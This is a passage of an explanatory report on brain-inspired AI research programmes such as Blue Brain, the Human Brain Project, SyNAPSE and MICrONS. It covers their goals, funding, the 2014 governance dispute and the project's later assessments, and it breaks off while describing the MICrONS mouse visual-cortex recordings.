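# What brain-inspired AI megaprojects teach about choosing among research paths to safer AI

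## What were the brain-inspired programmes, and what did they promise?

The brain-inspired AI programmes of the early twenty-first century were large research efforts that tried to achieve machine intelligence by studying or imitating the brain. Some aimed to simulate a brain on a supercomputer, while others aimed to map brain tissue and work out how it learns, or to build chips whose circuits imitate nerve cells. The best known are the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, the European Union's Human Brain Project, and two American programmes with military and intelligence sponsors, SyNAPSE and MICrONS. Public money paid for most of this work, though a few companies, such as Numenta and Vicarious in California, pursued the same goal with private capital.

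While these programmes ran, scaled deep learning overtook them. This approach trains large artificial neural networks with ever more data and computing power, and it produced today's chatbots and coding agents.

### How much brain is in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step, or *unit*, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is the fixed function, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The network's inputs might represent the pixels of a photograph, and its output might represent the probability that the photograph shows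 a dog.

Training sets a network's weights, which nobody writes by hand, through gradient descent. The designers choose a measure of error, the loss L. For each weight, the computer calculates how a slight increase would change the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. For example, if a network has a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3, its output is 1, the squared error is 4 and the slope ∂L/∂w is −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 1.44. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current large language models, learns essentially this way, with billions of weights and many steps.

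The units in artificial neural networks are based on a model of a nerve cell. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and showed that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations. Their networks did not learn, but in 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which adjusted its weights after each mistake. Gradient descent through many layers, which became popular in the 1980s, came more from calculus than from physiology.

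"Brain-inspired" is a matter of degree. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded Blue Brain, thought ordinary neural networks resembled the brain far too little. Markram (2006) complained that they use one summing node to represent an entire neuron. His software could divide a neuron into as many as 10,000 compartments, each with more than a dozen types of ion channel, the pores through which a cell's electrical current flows. The term *brain-like AI* applies to systems whose learning algorithm or architecture, not just their vocabulary, follows the brain's.

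Training sets a neural network's weights, but it doesn't explain how the finished network works. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can work out from a model's internals why it does what it does, and it is low for the largest current models. Developers therefore struggle to check what such a model has learned to pursue, or how it will act in situations that no test covered. Some people who worry about this look instead to AI that works more like a brain, or to AI that is interpretable by design, meaning that its makers constrain its architecture or training so that people can understand its internals.

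### Four ways to use a brain

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. For a cash register, the top level is what it computes, which is addition. The middle level is the algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical form, gears in an old machine and transistors in a new one. The levels are only loosely related, so gears and transistors can run the same algorithm, and someone could catalogue every gear without learning that the machine adds.

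The brain programmes differed in which level they copied and which they expected to get for free.

*Simulating the brain* means copying it at the physical level in as much detail as computers allow. If the cells and connections are right, the simulation should also reproduce the brain's algorithm, whether or not anyone understands it. The most ambitious version is whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Blue Brain aimed to build a generic template rather than a copy of any individual's brain.

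*Mapping the brain* treats the physical level as evidence. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a piece of tissue and map their connections in what is called a connectome. They then try to infer the algorithm from the recordings and the connectome, so that they can write it as ordinary software.

*Neuromorphic hardware* copies certain physical features of the brain onto a chip. Memory sits beside computation, and circuits usually send brief signals only in response to events. Such chips suit spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses over time instead of continuous numbers. This approach can save electricity even if it adds nothing to our understanding of intelligence.

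*Borrowing single ideas* means adapting an algorithm from the brain without copying the rest of its biology. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 on the theory that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, runs one common learning procedure built around prediction. Another co-founder, Dileep George, left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010 and worked on vision software with feedback connections like those of the visual cortex. This is the cheapest approach, and mainstream deep learning had already used it. The convolutional network, long the standard design for images, draws on experiments on cats around 1960 which found that cells in the visual cortex respond to small patches of the visual field.

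The simulation and mapping efforts are *neuroscience-first* programmes: the brain science comes first, and the AI is supposed to follow from it.

### What the programmes said they would do

Blue Brain began on 1 July 2005 as a joint venture of IBM and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). Its first goal was to model a column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, about half a millimetre across and one and a half tall, with some 10,000 neurons. Markram's laboratory had spent ten years preparing by recording from thousands of cells. The team planned to repair the digitised shape of each recorded neuron, generate variants of it, and insert ion channels until the model cell fired like the real one. Software would then pack the cells into the column and turn some of the places where their branches touched into 10 to 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal.

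Markram expected an accurate column within two years and a cellular model of the whole neocortex within five. A model of the entire brain, he wrote, "will probably take the next decade." He estimated that modelling a human brain would take about a million times more computing power than was available. Better algorithms might reduce that shortfall by a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips by up to 100, and custom chips by another 10 to 100. The most hopeful of those figures multiply to ten million, which is more than enough, but the least hopeful fall short. The estimate also leaves out the measurements that a human brain would require, when a tiny piece of rat cortex had taken a decade. Markram argued that modelling need not wait for complete data, because the models would guide the experiments.

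He could sound much less certain in person. Three months after the paper appeared, he told an audience in Boston that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. AI was also a minor aim, and circuit designs for intelligent devices come last in his list of ten things to learn from Blue Brain.

The Human Brain Project, which Markram also led at first, gave computing more prominence. Its proposal abstract, reproduced on a project page by CNRS, the French national research agency, promised that understanding the brain would lead to "fundamentally new computing technologies" as well as better medicine. In Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*, Markram described a virtual brain on which scientists would book time as astronomers book a telescope, and whose wiring plan would inspire "brainlike computers and intelligent robots." When the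 project won its funding in January 2013, the European Commission's *Les projets «Graphène» et «Cerveau humain» reçoivent une récompense historique* (2013) forecast brain-modelled devices that would overcome the limits of current computers in energy use, reliability and programmability, and prepare the way for intelligent systems that imitate the brain. The release listed 87 participating institutions.

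SyNAPSE came from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The computer scientist Dharmendra Modha noted the call for proposals in a blog post, *SyNAPSE* (April 2008), and by November he was leading IBM's winning team. In the call, which Modha quoted in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (2008), DARPA described programmable machines in complex real environments as "less efficient by a factor of one million to one billion" than biological systems. DARPA excluded research that would mainly improve existing practice and wanted "a new path forward for creating useful, intelligent machines."

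Modha said that conventional AI starts from a problem and then looks for an algorithm, whereas his field, "cognitive computing", would find the brain's core circuits first and the problems later. This is risky, because without a problem it is hard to tell whether an algorithm is any good. DARPA did set its own targets, though. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) describes plans for a simulated system of about a million neurons and ten billion synapses that would perform tasks "comparable to those routinely tested in mice." The agency wanted autonomous military robots for jobs that only humans could then do.

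Later statements of SyNAPSE's purpose put more emphasis on saving energy. A DARPA programme summary describes low-power computers for problems where power is the limit, and DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) describes the aim as a chip that handles difficult perception and control tasks while using much less energy. A chip could meet the energy goal and still fall far short of the new path to intelligent machines described in the 2008 call.

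MICrONS, sponsored by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, made the most direct promise about AI. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* described a loop in which teams would pose questions about the brain, answer them by experiment, and use the answers to write "ever more capable neurally derived machine learning algorithms." The agency wanted algorithms that could learn from a single example, group unlabelled data, and parse a scene into its parts, all "aiming towards human-like proficiency."

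The national brain projects in the United States and China were broader. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes the American BRAIN Initiative as concentrating on tools for neuroscientists. We can learn little about AI from its success or failure. China's project combines basic research on cognition with work on brain disease and brain-inspired computing.

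The Human Brain Project received €607 million in the end, €406 million of it from the EU, rather than the billion euros for which it is famous. In its release, the European Commission promised the billion over ten years, but it tied only up to €54 million to a specific budget, its 2013 work programme. Days earlier, Abbott (2013), in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds*, had reported that the Commission itself would pay about half a billion. McGill's *The Human Brain Project winner of the largest European scientific funding competition* gave the estimated cost as €1.19 billion. In a 2014 memo, the Commission divided the billion among the EU, its member states and "other sources".

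Funding figures for the other programmes are less complete. For SyNAPSE, the 2012 budget exhibit and its predecessor, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), give yearly sums, and IBM (2014) put its own team's share at about $53 million since 2008. The usual figure for MICrONS is $100 million, but on IARPA's page it appears only in the headlines of listed press articles. For Blue Brain, Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* gave only the price of the computer. For the BRAIN Initiative, SSTI, which tracks American science budgets, recorded only one agency's plans for one year.

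| Programme | Dates | Funder and money | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | From 2005 | EPFL and IBM; four computer racks at $2 million each, according to Discover | "simulate the brains of mammals with a high level of biological accuracy" (Markram's words) |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | EU, member states and others; €1 billion promised, €607 million received | "reconstruct the brain, piece by piece, in supercomputer-based models and simulations", as McGill put the goal |
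| SyNAPSE | From 2008 | DARPA; $17.0 million, $23.7 million and $29.6 million for fiscal 2010, 2011 and 2012, with $24.0 million requested for 2013 | "low-power electronic neuromorphic computers that scale to biological levels" |
| MICrONS | From 2016 | IARPA; about $100 million in press headlines, including $18.7 million for the Allen Institute | "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain" |
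| BRAIN Initiative | 2013–2026 | Several US agencies; DARPA alone planned about $80 million for fiscal 2015 | In its full name: "Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies" |
| China Brain Project | From 2021 | Chinese government | Explain cognition; apply the results to brain disease and brain-inspired computing |
| Numenta | From 2005 | Founders and private investors | Work out the principles of the neocortex and build machine intelligence on them |
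| Vicarious | From 2010 | Private investors | Reach general, human-like AI with models that borrow from the visual cortex |

The programmes promised knowledge, cures, efficiency and capability, but safer AI does not appear in the last column. The claim that a brain-like machine might be easier to trust is separate and needs its own evidence.

### Why the bets looked reasonable

In 2005 the brain was the only working example of general intelligence. Modha concluded from this that reverse-engineering it was "perhaps the cheapest and quickest way" to build machines with the mind's versatility, but that was a guess. A working brain proves that a physical system can be intelligent on about 20 watts. It doesn't show which of its thousands of features make it intelligent, or whether finding out is quicker than starting from something else.

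The equipment had changed. Modha argued that the time was right because neuroscience had enough quantitative data to support hypotheses, supercomputers could run very large simulations, and nanotechnology might soon match the brain's synapses for size and power. Markram pointed out that computers had gone from one arithmetic operation a second to 250 trillion in sixty years. Meanwhile, faster processors were running too hot, and DARPA warned in its budget documents that silicon was approaching fundamental limits. Conventional computers also do a lot of work moving data between memory and processor, which a brain does not have to do. A new kind of machine therefore looked necessary to engineers in 2008, whatever they thought about intelligence.

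Meanwhile neural networks, the obvious competitor, looked weak. They had been through several rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment, and the best image-recognition systems of the period relied on hand-designed features. That changed in autumn 2012, when a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. By then Blue Brain was seven years old, SyNAPSE was four, and the European contest that the Human Brain Project won was nearly over.

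Even so, many scientists had doubts. Lehrer (2008) reported in *Out of the Blue* that when Blue Brain launched, critics called it an expensive pipe dream and argued that neuroscience needed more molecular biologists, not a supercomputer. Their objection was about what would help neuroscience, so they did not need to foresee deep learning to make it.

The MICrONS teams, by contrast, knew when they started work that deep learning was already winning, so the case for their programme had to be narrower. Networks of the time needed thousands of labelled examples to learn what a child picks up from one or two, and IARPA's goals read like a list of what those networks still did badly. The programme was a bet that the cortex held the missing algorithms, and that a good enough map would reveal them before engineers found their own.

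## How did the Human Brain Project set its goals, and why did they change?

In a 2009 TED talk, Henry Markram promised to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer within ten years, and said he would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. Stefan Theil's Scientific American article *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* recounts the talk and puts the task at simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Blue Brain had started with a piece of rat cortex containing some 10,000 neurons.

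The forecast was vaguer in print, where it covered almost any outcome. Markram (2012) is a magazine article published the year before the project won its funding. According to a summary printed with it, digital brains might by 2020 represent "the inner workings of a single brain cell or even the whole brain".

The formal documents described the project's goals differently again. In 2012 the consortium said the project's task was to lay "the technical foundations" for a kind of brain research built on information and communication technology, and it repeated that statement in the project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. The grant proposal, which Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) quote in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, described a shared computing infrastructure that would emulate the brain's computational capabilities "ultimately", a term that set no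 deadline.

Some people supported the Human Brain Project because they wanted a simulated brain, and others because they wanted better tools for studying real ones. Much of the trouble in 2014 came from this ambiguity about the project's goal.

### A competition that favoured big promises

The European Commission designed its flagship competition as industrial policy as much as science. In 2009 its officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing and digital services, and they began planning research projects worth at least €1 billion each. The call for proposals followed in July 2010. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) lists scientific vision, societal impact and the size of the scientific community among the selection criteria. A proposal to model one patch of cortex well would probably have scored poorly on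 all three.

Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told Scientific American that the promises grew when someone in a meeting asked for a more exciting version, and that soon everyone repeated the bigger promise, "even the scientists." Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, told the magazine in 2023 that he doubted the project would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal."

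That is plausible, but the competition's other winner, the Graphene Flagship, is a partial counterexample. It set out to commercialise a material that already existed, which was ambitious engineering but did not depend on first solving one of the hardest problems in science. So a proposal could win without promising to solve such a problem, though perhaps not if it was about the brain.

A jury of 25 experts picked the two winners from six finalists. It included at least one neuroscientist, along with experts from other fields. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, to protect them from personal and professional repercussions. Such a jury was much better placed to judge whether a simulated brain would be valuable than whether anyone could build one in ten years.

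Many neuroscientists with the expertise to judge the project's promises joined despite their doubts. Frégnac and Laurent explained that such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again, and that researchers trusted the details would be worked out collectively. The bid originally counted on more than 240 laboratories, and their participation made the forecast look better supported than it was.

### What Blue Brain had built when it closed

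Blue Brain, the Swiss project behind the forecast, ran alongside the larger Human Brain Project and continued after it ended. By the time Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, it had produced a model of a mouse brain.

Progress was slower than Markram expected from the start. In 2006 he allowed two years for an accurate model of a column of rat cortex. A first draft of a rat cortical circuit appeared in *Cell* in October 2015, and the European Commission (2015) listed it among the Human Brain Project's achievements. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defined success as overcoming "most of the major obstacles" to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. The models are averages rather than copies of any particular animal. They are detailed for most of the mouse brain and simplified for the regions scientists know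 less well.

The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* page reports that the project modelled a total of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. A mouse has about that many neurons, and a human has about 1,200 times as many. In its closing statement, the project listed its main algorithms, including ones that grow the branches of model neurons, work out which neurons connect to each other, and simulate the whole mouse brain on a supercomputer. The team released more than 18 million lines of code, and a non-profit foundation took over in 2025 to offer virtual laboratories to other researchers.

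This is substantial engineering, and scientists can now test ideas about cortical wiring on a model. But every item on the list concerns building or running the simulation, rather than an ability such as learning a maze or recognising a smell. In Marr's terms, Blue Brain copied the physical level in great detail, but its closing list includes no algorithm used by the brain that was discovered through the simulation.

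### The quarrel of 2014

The Human Brain Project began work in October 2013, with €54 million from the EU for its first two and a half years. Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier ran it as a three-member executive committee. By spring 2014 they were planning the much larger second phase. Their plan dropped the cognitive neuroscience subproject, which studied functions such as memory, perception and decision-making. It also ended research on non-human primates and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases.

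The subproject's 18 laboratories left. Frégnac and Laurent described this as the resignation of 18 principal investigators, while the project's critics called it a "deletion". Markram said the conflict arose from a dispute over how to fund the project's different parts.

The cut hurt because the Commission planned to fund only a core team, which would get about €430 million. Most of the rest of the billion was supposed to come from "partnering projects". Scientists would raise money for these from national agencies and other sources, then ask the project's managers to admit them. Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) reported that some of the cognitive neuroscience work had moved to the partnering side, where it was no longer eligible for EU support. Laboratories that had publicly supported the bid now had to find their own funds. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that neuroscientists felt the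 organisers had used them for their credibility and their data.

On 7 July 2014, European neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They wrote that the project was too narrow and badly governed, and asked for a transparent review of its science and management. If the review could not fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual investigators. They also pledged to boycott the partnering projects if the Commission did not act, which was a serious threat because those projects had to supply about half of the budget.

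Reported signature counts differ because the letter stayed open for signing. It began with more than 150 names. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* reported more than 250, and Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported over 500 by 10 July. The count was above 750 by early September and eventually passed 800.

The project's members replied that the letter had "saddened" them and that it divided efforts to understand the brain, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. They also acknowledged "important concerns" and invited the signatories to a direct scientific exchange.

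The most substantial criticism was scientific. Frégnac and Laurent argued that a large simulation makes sense only when data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis. In 2014 neuroscientists had no detailed human connectome, no common format for their data, and no hypotheses for these simulations to test. Supporters compared the project to the Human Genome Project, which had also faced early criticism. But the genome project had a well-defined goal and its difficulties were mostly technological, whereas nobody could say what would count as understanding the brain.

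Markram had long answered the complaint about missing data by saying that the models would guide the experiments. That is reasonable as long as researchers then run those experiments, but the 2014 plan cut back the experimental work his argument depended on.

### Mediation and a new board

By September 2014 the Commission's experts had recommended bringing neuroscience back into the project. That month the project's board of directors set up a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. He worked with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. Scientific American reported that all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point.

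The committee found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors and therefore how the money was shared among 112 institutions. Their decisions benefited their own projects and those of several other board members. Markram also reported to the advisory boards and was a member of all of them. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist on the committee, said he could not remember a project of this size being so badly managed. Dayan had signed the open letter, so he was not neutral, but who sat on which board does not depend on his opinion.

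On the science, Pipa and colleagues list six key recommendations:

1. Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time available.
2. Concentrate on fewer activities.
3. Develop models at several scales that complement each other, together with computing platforms that make use of them.
4. Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience into the project.
5. Spend part of the budget on open calls for research from outside.
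6. Describe the mission and objectives clearly and faithfully.

In the first and last of these, the committee was politely saying that the original goal could not be achieved and had not been described honestly. Elsewhere it wrote more bluntly that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" and suffered a "loss of scientific credibility".

On 26 February 2015, before the mediator's report came out, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reported that a governing board of 22 members took over. The project's management accepted the mediator's recommendations on 19 March 2015, and he then published the full report. Pipa and colleagues date the report to March 2014, which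 must be a mistake, since the mediation had not yet begun.

A separate panel reviewed the project for the Commission in the same weeks. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* summed up the panel's message as reform or die. In slides for its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) called the review "positive" and reported that the project had met many of its first-year goals.

The concrete reforms included a requirement that every group, including Markram's, reapply for funding every two years. After an open call, the project set aside €8.9 million over two years for new work in systems and cognitive neuroscience. That was a tenth of the €89 million that CORDIS's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 1* records for the phase from April 2016 to March 2018. In March 2016, Ebell told funders that the "crisis is over" (Ebell (2016), *HBP update BoF*).

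Cognitive neuroscience was only partly restored to the project. Pipa and colleagues found that it received a smaller share of staff and money after the restructuring, and that the abrupt change of research groups in 2016 made it harder to connect the field with the rest of the project. They also thought the narrower programme eventually worked better. In the early years, findings about human cognition had rarely advanced the state of the art, mainly because the researchers had made too little use of the project's own infrastructure.

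The American BRAIN Initiative met similar scepticism when President Obama announced it in April 2013. US officials put the programme on hold, appointed 15 brain experts and spent a year letting scientists define it in public workshops. Under the resulting plan, many teams would compete for grants to develop tools for measuring and stimulating the brain. European neuroscientists had much the same argument after their project started, when jobs and reputations already depended on the outcome. This comparison doesn't show whether a better process would also have produced better AI.

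### From a simulated brain to a platform

In 2016 the project opened six computing platforms, for purposes such as brain simulation, neurorobotics and high-performance computing. They were "rather independent" at first, according to Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich who was the project's scientific director from 2016 to 2023. The project devoted its later phases largely to connecting them. This work produced EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure launched in 2019 that offers brain atlases, more than a thousand datasets, about 160 tools that work together, and access to supercomputers.

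The new goal was a retreat from the one in the TED talk, because the project never simulated a whole human brain at the level of cells. It was closer to the original plan as described in the consortium's 2012 statement about technical foundations.

The critics had not agreed on what they wanted either. Frégnac and Laurent had complained in 2014 that the project was turning into "an expensive database-management project", and its main legacy is a shared data platform. Dayan and Zachary Mainen, one of the letter's organisers, had always supported the work on data and software but objected to the claims about understanding the brain and curing its diseases. The turn to EBRAINS gave Dayan and Mainen much of what they had asked for, but offered much less to people who had joined to learn how the brain works.

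The project also received less money than planned. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that the mediators saw pressure from lower EU funding, widening scientific goals, and national agencies' reluctance to become partners. The final figures support their account, with €406 million coming from the EU and only about €200 million from everyone else. If each side was to provide half of the planned €1 billion, the EU fell about €94 million short and the partners about €300 million short. Pipa and colleagues call the whole €607 million EU funding, but the project's closing brochure describes the same sum as "including partner contributions".

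### The ten-year assessment

The Commission published its evaluation of the project in 2024, a year after it ended. Pipa and four colleagues wrote the evaluation and judged the project very favourably overall. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* stresses that the panel was independent. None of the five worked for the project, but all had taken part in its periodic reviews, so they knew it well and were in part assessing something they had helped to monitor. They also relied heavily on the project's own reports and on interviews with people such as Amunts.

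More than 500 Human Brain Project researchers at 155 institutions produced over 3,000 publications, including about 2,250 journal articles. They filed 92 patent applications, 12 of which had led to patents, and founded 12 start-ups. One start-up develops spinal implants for people with paralysis, and another develops a visual prosthesis for blind people.

The panel especially praised the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas. To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, photographed the slices and reassembled the images in three dimensions. Because brains differ, the maps give the probability that a given spot belongs to a given area, based on several people's brains. The atlas covers more than 200 areas, and scientists can attach data on other features, such as nerve fibres or gene activity.

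The other highlight was a model to guide epilepsy surgery. When drugs don't control a patient's seizures, surgeons can help by removing the tissue where the seizures start, if they can find it. The researchers use brain scans to build a network of the patient's brain regions and the connections between them. They model each region with equations that can produce seizure-like activity. They then use a statistical procedure to adjust the model's parameters until its activity matches recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. The fitted parameters indicate which regions are probably starting the seizures.

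This kind of simulation may turn out to be the project's most useful product, but it is far from what Markram promised. Each unit in the model represents a large population of neurons, so researchers don't have to reconstruct individual cells. Pipa and colleagues called such personalised modelling an "unforeseen" advance. They also noted that the project's whole-brain models could not yet represent functions such as cognition.

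A clinical trial called EPINOV began in June 2019 to test whether the models improve the success rate of surgery. It involves 356 patients at 11 French hospitals according to Scientific American, or 13 according to the panel. The panel was still waiting for the results when it finished its report in July 2024, so its enthusiasm was based on the method's promise and on earlier studies.

The panel was much less enthusiastic about AI. It noted that the original proposal did not mention AI at all, and took this as a sign of how quickly the field had changed. The omission was partly a difference in vocabulary, since the consortium had promised brain-like computing and Markram had talked about intelligent robots. But a project is unlikely to organise its work around producing AI if AI is not a stated goal.

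The project later made AI an explicit aim. Researchers studied how real synapses change and tried to turn the findings into learning rules for machines. One result was e-prop, a method for training spiking neural networks that is close to gradient descent but handles time in a more biologically realistic way. Other groups worked on attention, visual reasoning and navigation. The project also supported two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, that other programmes had started.

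Pipa and colleagues thought much of the AI research was good and noted that leading journals had published it. But they found the work "quite fragmented, without a clear coherence", with little direct impact on the applications the proposal had foreseen. Small groups had run separate experiments in parallel, and few of the results had reached EBRAINS or been tested in realistic settings. The panel had similar complaints about the robotics work, which had no overall strategy. Their executive summary alone would give a very different impression, because it describes "remarkable advances" in neuromorphic computing, robotics and AI.

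### What the indicators counted

The project set 15 key performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine. The panel singled out the indicators that counted the institutions using EBRAINS and those contributing data and models to it. These are sensible measures for an infrastructure project, because a platform fails if nobody uses it, however good its software is.

User counts are poor evidence about Markram's idea, which won the competition. A laboratory that downloads a rat brain atlas counts as a user, but the download doesn't show whether detailed simulation explains how a brain thinks or leads to better algorithms. As the goal moved from a simulated brain to a platform, success came to depend on adoption, and the project could exceed its targets without anyone finding out whether Markram had been right.

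The user counts also have problems. In September 2023 the project reported 8,475 "returning users" from 1,491 institutions. Pipa and colleagues warned that these figures might be biased because they did not separate out people and institutions that had logged in only once. They also had no exact count of users from outside the consortium, which would best show whether other scientists found the platform worth using. They argued that even a lower figure would be high for such a young platform, which may be true.

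### Two verdicts on the same decade

Frégnac, a critic who had been a member, told Scientific American in 2023 that the project's output was "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen who left after signing the open letter, said that he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and that this one had not. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never part of the project, blamed its lack of priorities. He said it had the goal of understanding the brain but no list of reasonable questions to answer.

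Markram replied that controversy naturally follows when science takes a new course, and that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite under a single vision. This explains the hostility better than it explains the results, because the project stopped following a single vision in 2015 and the critics were still complaining about fragmentation eight years later.

Amunts defended the project on different grounds, saying that a project of this size has to learn as it goes and that "not everything works from the very beginning". When the assessment came out, she said that the vision had been to change how neuroscience is done in the age of digital tools, and that the project had succeeded. If that was the aim, she has a good case. The atlas exists, researchers outside the project use it, and John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative at the National Institutes of Health, called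 EBRAINS a valuable tool. Ngai also defended large data-gathering efforts that don't start from a hypothesis, especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

The two camps disagree more about the project's purpose than about what happened. The panel praised the project's "significant flexibility" in redefining its goals, while Hansel thought it had never chosen any. Wolf's complaint is harder to answer, because the panel itself concluded that the human brain remains about as formidable a challenge as it was in 2013. Ten years may have been too short for the kind of breakthrough Wolf wanted, in which case the critics of 2013 were right about the forecast.

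EBRAINS nearly lost its funding when the project ended. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the call in June after negotiations. The money came in January 2024, for EBRAINS 2.0, which runs until the end of 2026. By the time of the assessment the platform had more than 10,000 users, and Pipa and colleagues urged its managers to make it easier to use and to show potential investors that it was worth paying for.

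## Did mapping part of a mouse brain produce better algorithms?

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, paid for MICrONS to improve machine learning, and brought in outside laboratories to test the resulting algorithms. MICrONS therefore had to show that it had improved AI, unlike the Human Brain Project, which did not have AI among its original goals. This makes MICrONS the clearest test so far of the idea that a good enough map of the brain will lead to better AI.

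The researchers made a far better map than most neuroscientists had thought possible. The gains in algorithms were modest. Networks trained with mouse data performed better on noisy pictures, but some of the same researchers later traced much of this improvement to the simple fact that mice have blurry vision.

### A bet with a referee

IARPA's programme managers join the agency for a few years, design a programme around a technical goal, choose contractors and judge their progress. Jacob Vogelstein set up MICrONS, and David Markowitz later ran it. Vogelstein explained the reasoning behind the programme in his January 2015 call for proposals, *New funding opportunity*. Neuroscientists knew a fair amount about single neurons and about whole brain regions, but little about circuits of hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons. Artificial networks had copied the brain's broad plan but were still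 "brittle", so what they lacked was presumably in those circuits. Many theorists also believed that the cortex repeats the same kinds of operation at each stage of processing. If so, a small, well-chosen piece of cortex would be enough to reveal those operations.

The last step was a hypothesis, and it was the reason to spend about $100 million on a cubic millimetre of tissue. In Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, Vogelstein explained that a theory of what the brain computes still leaves a programmer with millions of choices about how to implement it. He expected the map to help in writing software because measurements from real circuits would rule out most of those choices.

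Three teams competed, each with its own method. David Cox's team at Harvard planned to record from rats as they learned to recognise objects. Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon and George Church at Harvard's Wyss Institute wanted to label every neuron with a unique strand of DNA and read the wiring from the labels instead of using a microscope. Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine worked on mice with the Allen Institute and Princeton.

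Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia to evaluate if computational neuroscientists are on track* describes the plan for the five-year programme, which had three phases, each to end with a harder test of the algorithms. In the first test, an algorithm would see one computer-generated object and have to find the others in its class among thousands of images. In the second, it would sort unfamiliar images into classes as people do. The third would involve stretched, rotated or partly hidden objects, plus a difficult real-world task of each team's choice, such as captioning photographs. Sandia's staff planned to check beforehand that people sorted the test images as expected. They would also review how much neuroscience the algorithms really contained. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was the other testing partner.

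IARPA (2015) told bidders that it would set "waypoints" to check progress between the main milestones. The MICrONS tests measured what an algorithm could do, and the people running them had not built it. This was much better than the arrangement at the Human Brain Project, where the leaders sat on the bodies that were supposed to advise them.

The timetable was a weakness. In the first phase the teams had no new data, so they had to base their algorithms on the existing literature. The winning map took nine years, in a programme planned for five. Competition also declined. IARPA no longer listed Carnegie Mellon among its prime contractors by December 2020, or Harvard by January 2022, which left only the Baylor, Allen and Princeton team.

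### From a mouse watching films to a wiring diagram

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team made the map. The researchers began with a single mouse, bred so that its excitatory neurons, which prompt other neurons to fire, contained a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. Calcium rushes in when a neuron fires, so a microscope can detect the activity as flashes of light.

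Researchers at Baylor held the mouse's head still, let it run on a treadmill and showed it about 84 minutes of video in each of 14 recording sessions. The clips included scenes from *The Matrix* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*. The researchers showed six clips ten times per session so they could check how reliably each neuron responded.

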